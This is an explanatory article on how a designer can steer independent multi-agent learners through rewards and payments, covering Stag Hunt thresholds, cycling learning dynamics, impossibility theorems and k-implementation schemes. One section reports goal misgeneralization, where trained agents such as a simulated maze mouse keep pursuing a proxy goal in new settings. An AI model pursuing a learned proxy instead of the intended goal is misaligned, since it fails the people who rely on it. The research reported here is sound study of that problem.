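# Steering Independent Learning Agents with Reward Functions

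## What does it mean to steer agents that learn on their own?

Steering independent learning agents is a problem in game theory and in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent changes its behaviour to earn more of its own reward, and nobody coordinates them. A designer wants the group to settle into a particular joint behaviour, and can change the agents' rewards but not choose their actions.

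Joint behaviour means what all the agents do together, including the order in which they do it. Raffensperger (2013), in *Measuring and Influencing Sequential Joint Agent Behaviours*, wanted pairs of learning agents to take turns in games that model access to a communication medium. Turn-taking requires both agents and can be seen only over more than one moment of play. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, have economic cases in mind, such as a planner who pays individual subsidies so that people adopt a new technology. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) introduced the name "steering problem" in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*. They call the designer a mediator, while other papers use "principal" or "planner".

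### Agents, rewards and games

An agent here is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action. Its policy gives the probability that it will choose each available action in each situation. Its reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each combination of situation and action. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

With several agents, each agent's reward usually depends on what the others do. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of robots collecting apples on a grid. Each robot and each apple has a level, and robots can pick an apple only if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the apple's. A low-level robot beside a high-level apple earns nothing until a second robot joins it.

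The general model for such settings is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The game is in some state, here the positions of the robots and the remaining apples, and all agents choose an action at the same time. The state and the joint action determine each agent's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. The agents then choose again from the new state. If there is only one state, the game reduces to a table of payoffs.

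The best-known table is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In the textbook's version, both lose 1 if both cooperate, and both lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 5. Defecting is better against a cooperator (0 rather than −1) and against a defector (−3 rather than −5). An action is dominant if it is at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents do, and strictly dominant if it is always better, as defecting is here. So two self-interested agents get −3 each when they could have had −1. Games like this, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so, are called social dilemmas.

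In many games no action is dominant, because the best choice depends on what the others choose. The usual fallback is the Nash equilibrium, a joint behaviour from which no agent gains by changing only its own part. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game written as a table has at least one, though the agents may have to randomise. The definition requires only stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for everybody, as mutual defection is. A game can also have several equilibria of very different quality. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which one a group of learners ends up in, and much of the work on steering aims to influence that outcome.

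### How the agents learn

Q-learning is the learning rule that comes up most often. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, use a stripped-down form of it for games with a single state. The agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a earns. After taking the action and receiving a reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way toward r:

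Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.1 and the current estimate is 0.5, a single reward of 0 lowers the estimate to 0.45. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. In a game with many states, it keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. It adds the discounted best estimate for the next state to each reward, which is how it can learn to walk across the grid for an apple.

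An independent learner applies this rule to its own actions and rewards, and ignores what the other agents did. For such a learner, the other agents are part of the environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. Claus and Boutilier contrasted it with a joint-action learner, which observes the others and keeps an estimate for each combination of actions. In repeated games where both agents received the same reward, the joint-action learners did only slightly better, and where there were several equilibria, neither kind of learner reliably found the best one.

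Theorists often make assumptions about an agent's results rather than its learning rule. The usual assumption concerns regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one agent sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, earning −21 in total. If it had defected every time against the same moves by the other agent, it would have earned −15, so its regret is 6, or 0.6 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as play continues.

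Many different algorithms meet this condition, so a result about no-regret learners applies to many kinds of agents. Zhang and colleagues assume nothing else about how the agents behave. Huang and colleagues object that the condition is more demanding than it looks, since it typically requires an agent to process its whole history carefully, while people rely heavily on recent experience. Low regret also doesn't guarantee high reward. The regret calculation holds the other agent's moves fixed, so two agents that always defect have no regret, even though each receives −3 in every round.

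### Where the designer stands

Adding reward terms to guide learning toward a goal is called reward shaping. How much it can achieve depends a good deal on whose rewards the designer is allowed to change, and the literature covers three different arrangements.

The designer has the most power when they write every agent's whole reward. This is the natural assumption when one organisation builds all the agents, as with a fleet of warehouse robots. Raffensperger, for example, ran pairs of Q-learning agents under a wide range of reward functions to find out which ones led to turn-taking. He then gave a method for constructing a reward function that makes a chosen joint behaviour the only Nash equilibrium of a stochastic game, if such a function exists. Sometimes the designer has this power over only some of the agents. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish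 ones* (2017) changes how one agent of a pair learns and leaves the other to pursue its own reward.

More often the agents already have their own interests, and the designer can only add payments to them. In the model of Huang and colleagues, an agent with reward r learns from r + u, where u is the designer's payment. The payment is capped and can't be negative, so the designer can't fine the agents. They judge a scheme by its steering gap, which is how far the agents' final policies fall short of the goal, and its steering cost, which is how much the designer pays out. Both measures are necessary because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a designer with an unlimited budget can pay the agents to do anything.

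The payments can change over time. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (2024) treats steering as a control engineering problem, with incentives that respond to the agents' changing behaviour. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, consider a designer who does not initially know what the agents want and sees only the outcome of each round. Their designer also sends the agents recommendations, as the designer does in some of Zhang and colleagues' results.

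The remaining possibility is that whoever wants to steer the agents is one of them and rewards the others. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let each agent give away some of its own reward along with its ordinary action. This avoids the need for a supervisor who can alter everyone's rewards, which they consider a strong assumption. But the giver loses the reward it gives away, and Wang and colleagues prove that in a game played once, any action with a gift is strictly worse for the giver than the same action without it. No one gives anything in equilibrium, so gifts can make a difference only while the agents are still learning.

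### The game of Stag and Hare

A simple game shows what a payment does. Two agents each choose Stag or Hare. Catching a stag takes both agents, so an agent that chooses Stag receives a payoff of 1 if the other also chooses Stag and 0 otherwise. An agent can catch a hare alone, so choosing Hare always gives a payoff of 0.5.

| An agent's own choice | Other agent plays Stag | Other agent plays Hare |
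|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If both agents play Stag, one that switches alone lowers its reward from 1 to 0.5, and if both play Hare, switching alone lowers it from 0.5 to 0. Neither action is therefore dominant, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria, although both playing Stag is worth twice as much to each agent.

Let p be the probability that the other agent plays Stag. Playing Stag then earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p, while Hare earns 0.5. Stag is the better choice only if p is above 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 the agents are indifferent, which makes a third equilibrium, but the slightest push in either direction upsets it.)

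Suppose both agents start with the same probability of playing Stag, and each shifts toward whichever action currently earns more. If they start above 0.5, Stag earns more, and each agent's shift toward it makes it more attractive to the other, until both always play Stag. The same feedback leads both to always play Hare if they start below 0.5. If the starting probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, half of all pairs end up playing Stag and half Hare.

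In published versions of the game, the other agent must play Stag more often before Stag becomes the better choice. With the payoffs that Huang and colleagues use, and also with those in the textbook, it must do so more than two thirds of the time. In Wang and colleagues' standard case, an agent that hunts the stag alone loses 6, which raises the threshold to seven eighths. Learners that begin by playing each action half the time are well below these thresholds. According to Albrecht and colleagues, independent Q-learners tend to find early on that Stag often pays nothing, so they play Hare more, which makes Stag even worse for each other.

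Suppose a designer now adds a flat bonus b for playing Stag, whatever the other agent does. Stag earns p + b, and it beats Hare whenever

p + b > 0.5, that is, p > 0.5 − b.

A bonus of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. Pairs that start above 0.3 now end in Stag, so the share of pairs that do so rises from 50% to 70%.

The designer has influence here, because the bonus changes where some groups end up and makes the outcome it wants more likely. Control would guarantee that outcome wherever the learners start, which a bonus of 0.2 does not do. A pair that starts at 0.2 earns 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 on average from Stag, still less than the 0.5 from Hare, so it drifts to Hare. The gain of 20 percentage points also depends on the even spread of starting points. The same bonus would switch every pair from Hare to Stag if they all started between 0.3 and 0.5, but none if they all started below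 0.3.

In a game this simple, a large enough bonus gives the designer full control. Once b exceeds 0.5, even an agent that is certain to hunt alone does better with Stag. Stag is then strictly dominant, and every pair of learners that moves toward the better action ends up playing it. But the designer pays the bonus to both agents in every round, which comes to more than 1 per round, while moving a pair from Hare to Stag raises their joint earnings from the game by only 1, from 1 to 2. A flat bonus is wasteful because it keeps paying agents that are already hunting together. Paying only when a hunter is left alone would avoid most of the expense.

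The designer's position matters as much as the size of the bonus. A designer who writes the whole reward function can set the payoff for Hare to −0.1, which makes Stag strictly dominant and requires no extra reward. A designer who is also a participant has much less influence. If the first agent promises the second a gift of 0.2 whenever the second plays Stag, the second agent's threshold falls to 0.3, but the first agent's stays at 0.5 because it owes the gift whichever action it takes. If both start at 0.4, the second agent begins to move toward Stag while the first moves toward Hare, and where they finish depends on which learns faster.

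## Why can a designer usually influence the group but not control it?

In Stag and Hare, a bonus above 0.5 guarantees that both agents end up hunting the stag. Designers rarely have such a guarantee elsewhere. The reasons concern who owns the agents, how groups of learners behave, and what an agent learns from its reward. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and each can be addressed in some cases.

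### Who owns the agents

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) expect firms and individuals to train AI agents separately, each for its own ends, then release them into a shared environment. Two rival delivery companies, for example, might run routing agents on the same roads. Neither would let an outsider rewrite its agent's policy or want a common reward that credits its agent for the other company's deliveries. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) rule out central training with a global reward for this reason and because it scales poorly to large populations. The designer can then influence the agents only through incentives.

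Some designers do own every agent. The operator of a warehouse fleet, for example, can train all its robots together and does not have to steer them through separate rewards. The usual method is centralized training with decentralized execution, in which the training program has access to every agent's observations and actions, but each agent afterwards acts on its own observations alone. The ownership argument does not apply to such a designer, though some of the difficulty remains.

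Scale partly explains why a designer usually can't control the group. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) notes that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, joint actions at each step. The number of policies grows even faster, because an agent can respond differently to each history of observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) puts the number of policies at about |A|^(|O|^H) for an agent with |A| actions, |O| possible observations and H steps. With two actions, two observations and three steps, one agent has 2⁸ = 256 policies, and ten agents have 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, joint policies. Training methods avoid searching all of these by combining separate estimates for each agent into a value for the joint action. Scale is therefore more of an obstacle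 to guaranteeing the best joint behaviour than to training the agents together.

Joint training also can't give a robot information it will lack when it acts, and it covers only the agents that took part. According to *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on teamwork with unfamiliar partners, teams that train together often settle on arbitrary conventions that fail with new partners. An operator that later buys robots from another manufacturer again has to influence agents it did not train.

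*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured the effect of divided ownership by comparing teams in which each user had their own language-model agent with a single coordinator serving everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The models were not learning from rewards during the experiment, so the gap reflects a failure to coordinate rather than a failure of training.

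Stricter instructions can close the gap, however. In a simulated clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, they raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But the experimenters could instruct every agent, and a designer usually can't instruct other people's agents. When the budget is too small, a coordinator also has to drop somebody's jobs. That user may prefer their own agent, even if the coordinator would achieve a better total for the group.

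### Learners that go round in circles

Even if the owners let the designer set the rewards, and the designer makes the desired joint behaviour the only Nash equilibrium, the agents may never settle there. Rock-paper-scissors is an example. A win earns 1, a loss earns −1 and a tie earns 0, and the only equilibrium is for both agents to play each action a third of the time.

Suppose both agents start by playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Each agent gradually plays an action more often if it earns more than the agent's average, and less often if it earns less. The action's probability grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus that average. This rule, called the replicator dynamics, is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm.

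| Both agents' mix (rock, paper, scissors) | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

At first paper earns the most, so both agents play it more and play scissors less. Rock then loses to paper more often, so they play rock less too, which brings them to the second row. There scissors earns the most, and playing it more brings them to the third row, where rock earns the most and the agents move back toward where they began.

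A short calculation shows that the agents never reach the equilibrium. If R, P and S are the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, then rock earns S − P, paper earns R − S and scissors earns P − R. The average payoff is zero because the agents are identical and one's gain is the other's loss. The three growth rates therefore add up to zero, so the product R × P × S never changes. It starts at 1/32, but at the equilibrium it would be 1/27.

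*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) extends this to a wide class of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If some equilibrium uses every action, play from almost all starting points returns arbitrarily close to where it began, again and again. Over a full lap, each action's share is exactly a third, so a designer who looks only at long-run frequencies would think the agents had reached equilibrium. A guarantee of low regret doesn't help either, because it also concerns averages.

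Rewards can change the pattern. If the designer adds a small bonus to every win, so that a win adds more than a loss subtracts, the product rises whenever play is away from the equilibrium, and the laps shrink toward it. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the laps widen. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) describes the same contrast for agents that always move toward their current best reply. They converge in some versions of the game, but in others almost all of them end up circling a fixed triangle forever.

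Such cycles can be hard to disrupt. In 1964 Shapley found a game, similar to rock-paper-scissors, in which agents that best respond to each other's past play never reach the only equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes the outcome as a loop of six joint actions and proves that such loops are stable when they have no profitable way out. A small temporary payment would therefore not dislodge the agents.

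### Why no learning rule works everywhere

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a very large class of learning rules cannot avoid these problems. Learning is uncoupled if each agent's adjustment depends on its own payoff function and on what all the agents are currently doing, but not on the other agents' payoff functions. Independent learners fit this description. For some families of games in which each game has a single equilibrium, no smooth uncoupled rule makes that equilibrium stable and leads to it in every game of the family. This holds even if the agents don't try to increase their payoffs.

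Their example has three agents in a circle, each choosing A or B and each wanting to differ from the next. An agent earns 1 if it plays B while the next plays A, and *a* if it plays A while the next plays B, where *a* is close to 1 and can vary between agents. Matching earns nothing. In equilibrium the agents must randomise, and each agent's probabilities must make the agent before it indifferent between A and B. The first agent must therefore play A with probability *a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the third agent's number. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the proof and describes the equilibrium as controlled by a hidden parameter.

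In the game where every a equals 1, all three agents should play A half the time. Suppose the first agent plays A with probability 0.52 and the other two are at 0.5. These probabilities are the equilibrium of a neighbouring game, where the third agent's number is 0.52/0.48, so a rule that works in that game must leave the first agent at 0.52. But the first agent's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at 0.52 in the original game, where it should return to 0.5. The same argument applies to the other two agents, so no agent corrects its own small errors. The growth rates of small errors near an equilibrium add up to the sum of the agents' responses to their own errors, which is zero here. Stability would require all the growth rates to be negative, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

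The obstacle is that agents don't know each other's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that moving straight toward the equilibrium would always work, but an agent needs everyone's payoffs to know where it is. A designer therefore can't just create a good equilibrium and assume that the agents will find it. The theorem doesn't prove that steering must fail, though, because a designer who knows those payoffs can supply the missing information through recommendations, or through payments that depend on them.

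Uncoupled learners can reach a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal suggests an action to each agent and none gains by ignoring it. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that random experimentation and recall of the last two rounds are also enough to reach a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises, if the game has one. The agents are in effect searching for it, which can be slow. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in some games with two actions per agent, any uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of agents even to get near a Nash equilibrium. Giving learners extra internal variables doesn't produce a universal rule either, since each rule of the type examined in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) fails in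 some game.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction on information and lets agents use everything, including each other's payoffs. The learning rule must be deterministic and continuous, and it must stay put at every equilibrium. From everywhere else, some measure of distance must keep falling until play reaches an equilibrium, and connected equilibria must all have the same value on this measure. The paper gives a game with two agents and three actions each for which no such rule exists. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all possible joint strategies has no hole. Such a rule would shrink the whole space onto the loop, which is impossible for the same reason that a rubber disc can't shrink onto its own rim without tearing.

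This theorem is more general than the 2003 one but matters less to a designer. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, stress that it relies on a very strict definition of convergence and on a game whose loop of equilibria is a numerical coincidence. Almost any small payment would break the coincidence. (An earlier version by Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), has a result that survives small changes to the payoffs. It concerns approximate equilibria, and it requires the rule to treat all of them, and nothing else, as places where play can come to rest.)

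In games without such coincidences, a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it does converge. But the rule requires finding an equilibrium, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule is similarly hard to compute, but they have not proved it. Unlike the agents, a designer has already chosen the target and doesn't have to search for one, but it does have to make going there worthwhile for each agent.

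### When learning does settle

Hart and Mas-Colell list several classes of games in which some uncoupled rules converge: two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games solvable by dominance. In a potential game, when any one agent switches actions, a single function of the joint action changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. A game is solvable by dominance if repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves a single outcome. Convergence also depends on the rule. In rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, the replicator dynamics cycle, but agents that move toward their best reply converge.

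Convergence still isn't control. Stag and Hare is a potential game, and learners there do settle, but on Hare if they start too low.

Exploration can remove this dependence on the starting point. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer et al., 2025) studies Q-learners with an exploration rate T. They settle only where each action's probability is proportional to exp(R/T), where R is the action's current reward. They nearly always choose the best action when T is close to zero, and choose almost at random when T is large. Above a critical value of T, there is only one point where the agents can settle, and they reach it from any start. Below that value, agents with aligned interests can settle at different points depending on where they start, while agents with opposed interests behave chaotically.

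For large groups in randomly generated games with many actions, they find that the critical rate is roughly

T = (Γ + 1) × √(e(p − 1)),

where p is the number of agents, e is about 2.718, and Γ measures how closely their payoffs agree, from 0 for unrelated payoffs to 1 for identical ones. On their scale, which adjusts for the number of actions, 11 agents with unrelated payoffs need a rate of about 5.2, and 101 agents need 16.5. Identical payoffs double both figures. So larger groups need more randomness to be predictable, and so do groups whose interests agree, because they have more equilibria to get stuck in. Simulations with two, three and five agents broadly matched the theory, though it tended to overstate the rate required.

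The game of Stag and Hare shows the drawback of this randomness. With T = 0.3 and no bonus, learners of this kind always end up playing Stag half the time, wherever they start, which is predictable but not what the designer wants. Adding the bonus of 0.2 moves the single resting point to 87% Stag. The bonus now works from any start, whereas without exploration it left every pair that started below 0.3 playing Hare. However, the two agents hunt together in only about 76% of rounds, because each still tries Hare 13% of the time.

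A designer who can only add payments doesn't choose T, which is part of the agents' learning rule. A designer who writes the whole reward can get the same effect as raising T by scaling down all rewards, since only the ratio of R to T matters.

### The reward given and the goal learned

Agents that behave as intended during training may still behave differently in new conditions, because a reward selects among policies only by how well they score in training. If two goals lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the intended one. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

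Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The mouse earned a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which was in the top left corner in most training mazes. When tested on mazes with the cheese elsewhere, a mouse given ordinary training went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of its training mazes had also had the cheese elsewhere. In another version, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the mouse learned to go to the cheese when just 1% of the training mazes had it off the dish.

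The reward was correct in every maze. But if only 1% of mazes have the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward, and training may never remove such a small flaw. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with methods that keep returning to the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner experiment, all of these methods worked when 1% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a harder task with keys and chests, however, one of them did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score.

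A designer can use this remedy only if they can choose the situations in which the agents train, which again depends on ownership. A designer who rewards other people's agents also starts after those agents have had other training, which can still affect their behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach a particular coloured shape, then trained most of them to reach a second one. The agents had fairly consistent preferences when tested in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects. A simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. After training on the second goal, the agents still valued features of the first, even features that the second goal did not share.

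Both experiments used single agents, so applying their results to groups is an inference. It is a fairly natural one, because the other agents in a group are part of the conditions each agent faces, and a new partner can be as unfamiliar as a new maze. The problem is less serious while the agents keep learning and the designer keeps rewarding them, because mistakes then lower their reward and they have a chance to correct their behavior. It matters most once training has stopped, or when even one mistake would do too much harm.

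### If payments were unlimited

A designer with unlimited money who sees every action and can pay in every situation could offer each agent more for its part in the target behaviour than it could gain by doing anything else, now or later in the game. Each part would then be strictly dominant, which gives the same guarantee as the large bonus in Stag and Hare. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on what the agents could gain elsewhere, not their exact payoffs.

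Guaranteeing that an agent acts as the designer wants can require a much larger incentive than influencing it. In Escape Room, a game that Yang and colleagues (2022) use to test incentives, an agent earns a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. In the two-agent version, one agent at the lever is enough. An added reward slightly above 1 makes pulling worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise earn nothing. But if the other agent is already at the lever, this agent could earn 10 at the door instead, so the designer must offer more than 11 to make it pull the lever whatever the other does.

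A designer with enough money can change a game into one where ordinary learning succeeds. Nothing in the theory of learning prevents this, because the theorems only rule out a learning rule that succeeds in every game. Designers fail to control a group because they can't afford the payments needed, can't see the actions they would have to pay for, or can't keep paying wherever the agents go.

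## Which joint behaviours can rewards make the only stable outcome?

Even if a designer knows the game exactly and can set the rewards before learning starts, making the target behaviour a Nash equilibrium may not change what the agents learn. In Stag and Hare, both agents playing Stag is already an equilibrium, yet pairs that start below the threshold still end up playing Hare. Games with many states have the same problem. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that finite Markov games always have an equilibrium but typically have several, which can differ greatly in each agent's reward and in the total reward.

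Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, pose the design problem in two versions. In the weak version, the designer judges a scheme by its best equilibrium, optimistically assuming that the agents will select it. In the strong version, the designer judges it by its worst. A designer who can't choose the agents' actions has little reason to be optimistic, but doesn't need to be if the target is the only equilibrium. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, therefore require a unique equilibrium, so that the agents have no other to find, whatever method they use to solve the game.

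If every agent has a strictly dominant action, those actions form the only equilibrium. A game can also have a single equilibrium without any dominant actions, as rock-paper-scissors does.

### Paying only when somebody deviates

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, consider a designer who can influence agents only by promising payments that depend on what all the agents do. The agents believe these promises, but the designer can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anybody. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that the agents avoid dominated actions, meaning those for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. A scheme is a k-implementation if this assumption is enough to produce the target behaviour and the designer then pays at most k in total.

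One paper opens with an example in which two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast machine earns 6, and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4. If they share a machine, each earns half as much (3 on the fast machine, 2 on the slow one). A designer who wants them to use different machines promises the first agent an extra 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second agent an extra 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent now does better on the fast machine whether the second chooses fast (13 against 4) or slow (6 against 2). The second agent does better on the slow machine whether the first chooses fast (4 against 3) or slow (12 against 6). The first agent therefore chooses the fast machine and the second chooses the slow one, and the designer pays nothing because they never share a machine.

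The same trick works for any pure Nash equilibrium, that is, one in which no agent randomises. Let zᵢ be agent i's part in the target, let y be any combination of actions by the other agents, and let Uᵢ be agent i's payoff. The most that agent i could gain by abandoning its part when the others play y is

Gᵢ(y) = max over x of Uᵢ(x, y) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, y).

Here x ranges over all of agent i's actions, including zᵢ itself, so Gᵢ(y) is never negative. The designer promises to pay agent i exactly Gᵢ(y) if it plays zᵢ while the others play y, and nothing if it plays anything else. Playing zᵢ then earns

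Uᵢ(zᵢ, y) + Gᵢ(y) = max over x of Uᵢ(x, y),

which is as much as any action can earn against y. This holds for every y, so zᵢ is never worse than an alternative. To make it sometimes better, the designer adds a small amount to one of the promises that apply when another agent has left the target. That makes zᵢ weakly dominant: never worse than any other action, and better in at least one case.

If everyone complies, agent i receives Gᵢ(y), where y is the others' part of the target. In a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by deviating alone, so this payment is zero for every agent. If the target isn't an equilibrium, no scheme can make it stable without paying the agents. An agent that could gain 3 by deviating while the others comply needs at least 3 to stay, and the designer has to pay it every time the target occurs. The total payment for a target is therefore the sum of what each agent could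 gain by deviating from it alone.

To sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer must keep paying the agents. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0 instead of −1, so when both cooperate the designer must pay each agent 1 per round, or 2 in total. The designer must also promise slightly more than 2 to an agent that cooperates while the other defects, because cooperating then yields −5 and defecting −3. This second reward is never paid while both agents cooperate.

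### Stag and Hare again

Both agents playing Stag is an equilibrium, so its price is zero. The designer promises c to an agent that plays Stag while the other plays Hare. With c = 0.6, an agent's payoffs become:

| An agent's own choice | Other agent plays Stag | Other agent plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Stag is better in both columns, so it is strictly dominant. The same is true for any c above 0.5. Learners that move toward the better action end up both hunting stag, and from then on the designer adds no reward, whereas a flat bonus of 0.6 would add a total of 1.2 in every round.

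If c is exactly 0.5, Stag is only weakly dominant, and both agents playing Hare is still an equilibrium because an agent facing Hare earns 0.5 whichever action it chooses. A slightly larger promise removes this equilibrium. With smaller promises, the outcome again depends on where the agents start. Stag earns p + (1 − p)c on average, where p is the probability that the other agent plays Stag, and this exceeds 0.5 only if p is above (0.5 − c)/(1 − c). For c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.375, compared with 0.3 for a flat bonus of the same size. The flat bonus lowers the threshold more because the agent collects it whatever the other agent does.

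Zhang and colleagues use a version that requires less calculation. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the designer can pay 1 to any agent that plays its part while another agent doesn't. This makes a pure equilibrium weakly dominant, but learners may still drift to other actions that do equally well. To make the target action strictly dominant, they add a small bonus α for playing it, which the designer must pay even when everyone complies. The bonus matters in games where an agent can leave the target without losing anything. It is unnecessary in Stag and Hare, where an agent that leaves a successful hunt loses 0.5.

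### What the designer has to see

A promise of this kind works only if the agents trust it and the designer can observe what they did. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026), which applies the theorem to transport operators, notes that cities already make comparable commitments in performance-based transit contracts. Trust matters less with independent learners, since they respond to the rewards they receive and don't need to understand an offer. But they can therefore discover the payment for hunting alone only by hunting alone and receiving it, so the designer may have to pay a lot before the agents reach the target, where the payments stop.

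Agents' choices are harder to observe when they move in sequence. Suppose the hunt ends as soon as one agent plays Hare. Agents due to move later never act, so the designer can't tell whether they deserve the payment for playing Stag. Zhang and colleagues show that in a sequential stag hunt of this type, the designer can't make Stag even weakly dominant without also paying agents when everyone plays Stag. The free scheme works only if the designer can distinguish an agent that chose the target action from one that had no chance to deviate.

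Private information can make a target impossible to implement. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which an agent privately learns which of two games it is playing, and should choose U in the first and D in the second. Against one of the other agent's actions, D pays 7 more than U in the first game, while U pays 1 more than D in the second. To make the target dominant, the designer would have to add at least 7 more to U than to D in the first game, and at least 1 more to D than to U in the second. But the designer sees only the action, so the added payments must be the same in both games, and no budget is large enough to meet both conditions. This problem does not arise in every game. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that in a family of auctions for bundles of goods, the designer can implement equilibria of this kind at no cost, because the designer can check the form of each bid and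 buyers gain nothing by misreporting within that form.

### Targets that involve chance

In the example with two machines, the designer's target gives 6 to the agent on the fast machine and 4 to the agent on the slow one. A fairer target is the equilibrium in which both agents randomise, choosing the fast machine 80% of the time. But each then earns only 3.6 on average, less than the agent on the slow machine earned before. Tossing a coin each round to decide who gets the fast machine would be better, since each agent would earn 5 on average.

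Monderer and Tennenholtz show that randomised equilibria are also free if the designer can see the probabilities that the agents use, as a system administrator can by reading the programs that users submit. Usually the designer sees only the actions, and a single choice of the fast machine doesn't reveal whether an agent chooses it 80% of the time or always. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the designer can still get both the randomised equilibrium and the coin toss for free by sending the agents private recommendations. Zhang and colleagues find that recommendations are sometimes necessary. In one of their games the best equilibrium is randomised, and payments that shrink to zero on average can't steer agents to it without recommendations.

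Payments for individual actions can't make a randomised strategy strictly dominant, because the strategy earns a weighted average of what its actions earn and so can't earn more than all of them. The designer can still try to make it part of a unique equilibrium, and Wu and colleagues solve this problem for two-player zero-sum games. Their designer changes the payoffs so that whatever one agent gains, the other loses. A designer who can only add payments has less power than this.

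### When a zero-sum game can have the target as its only equilibrium

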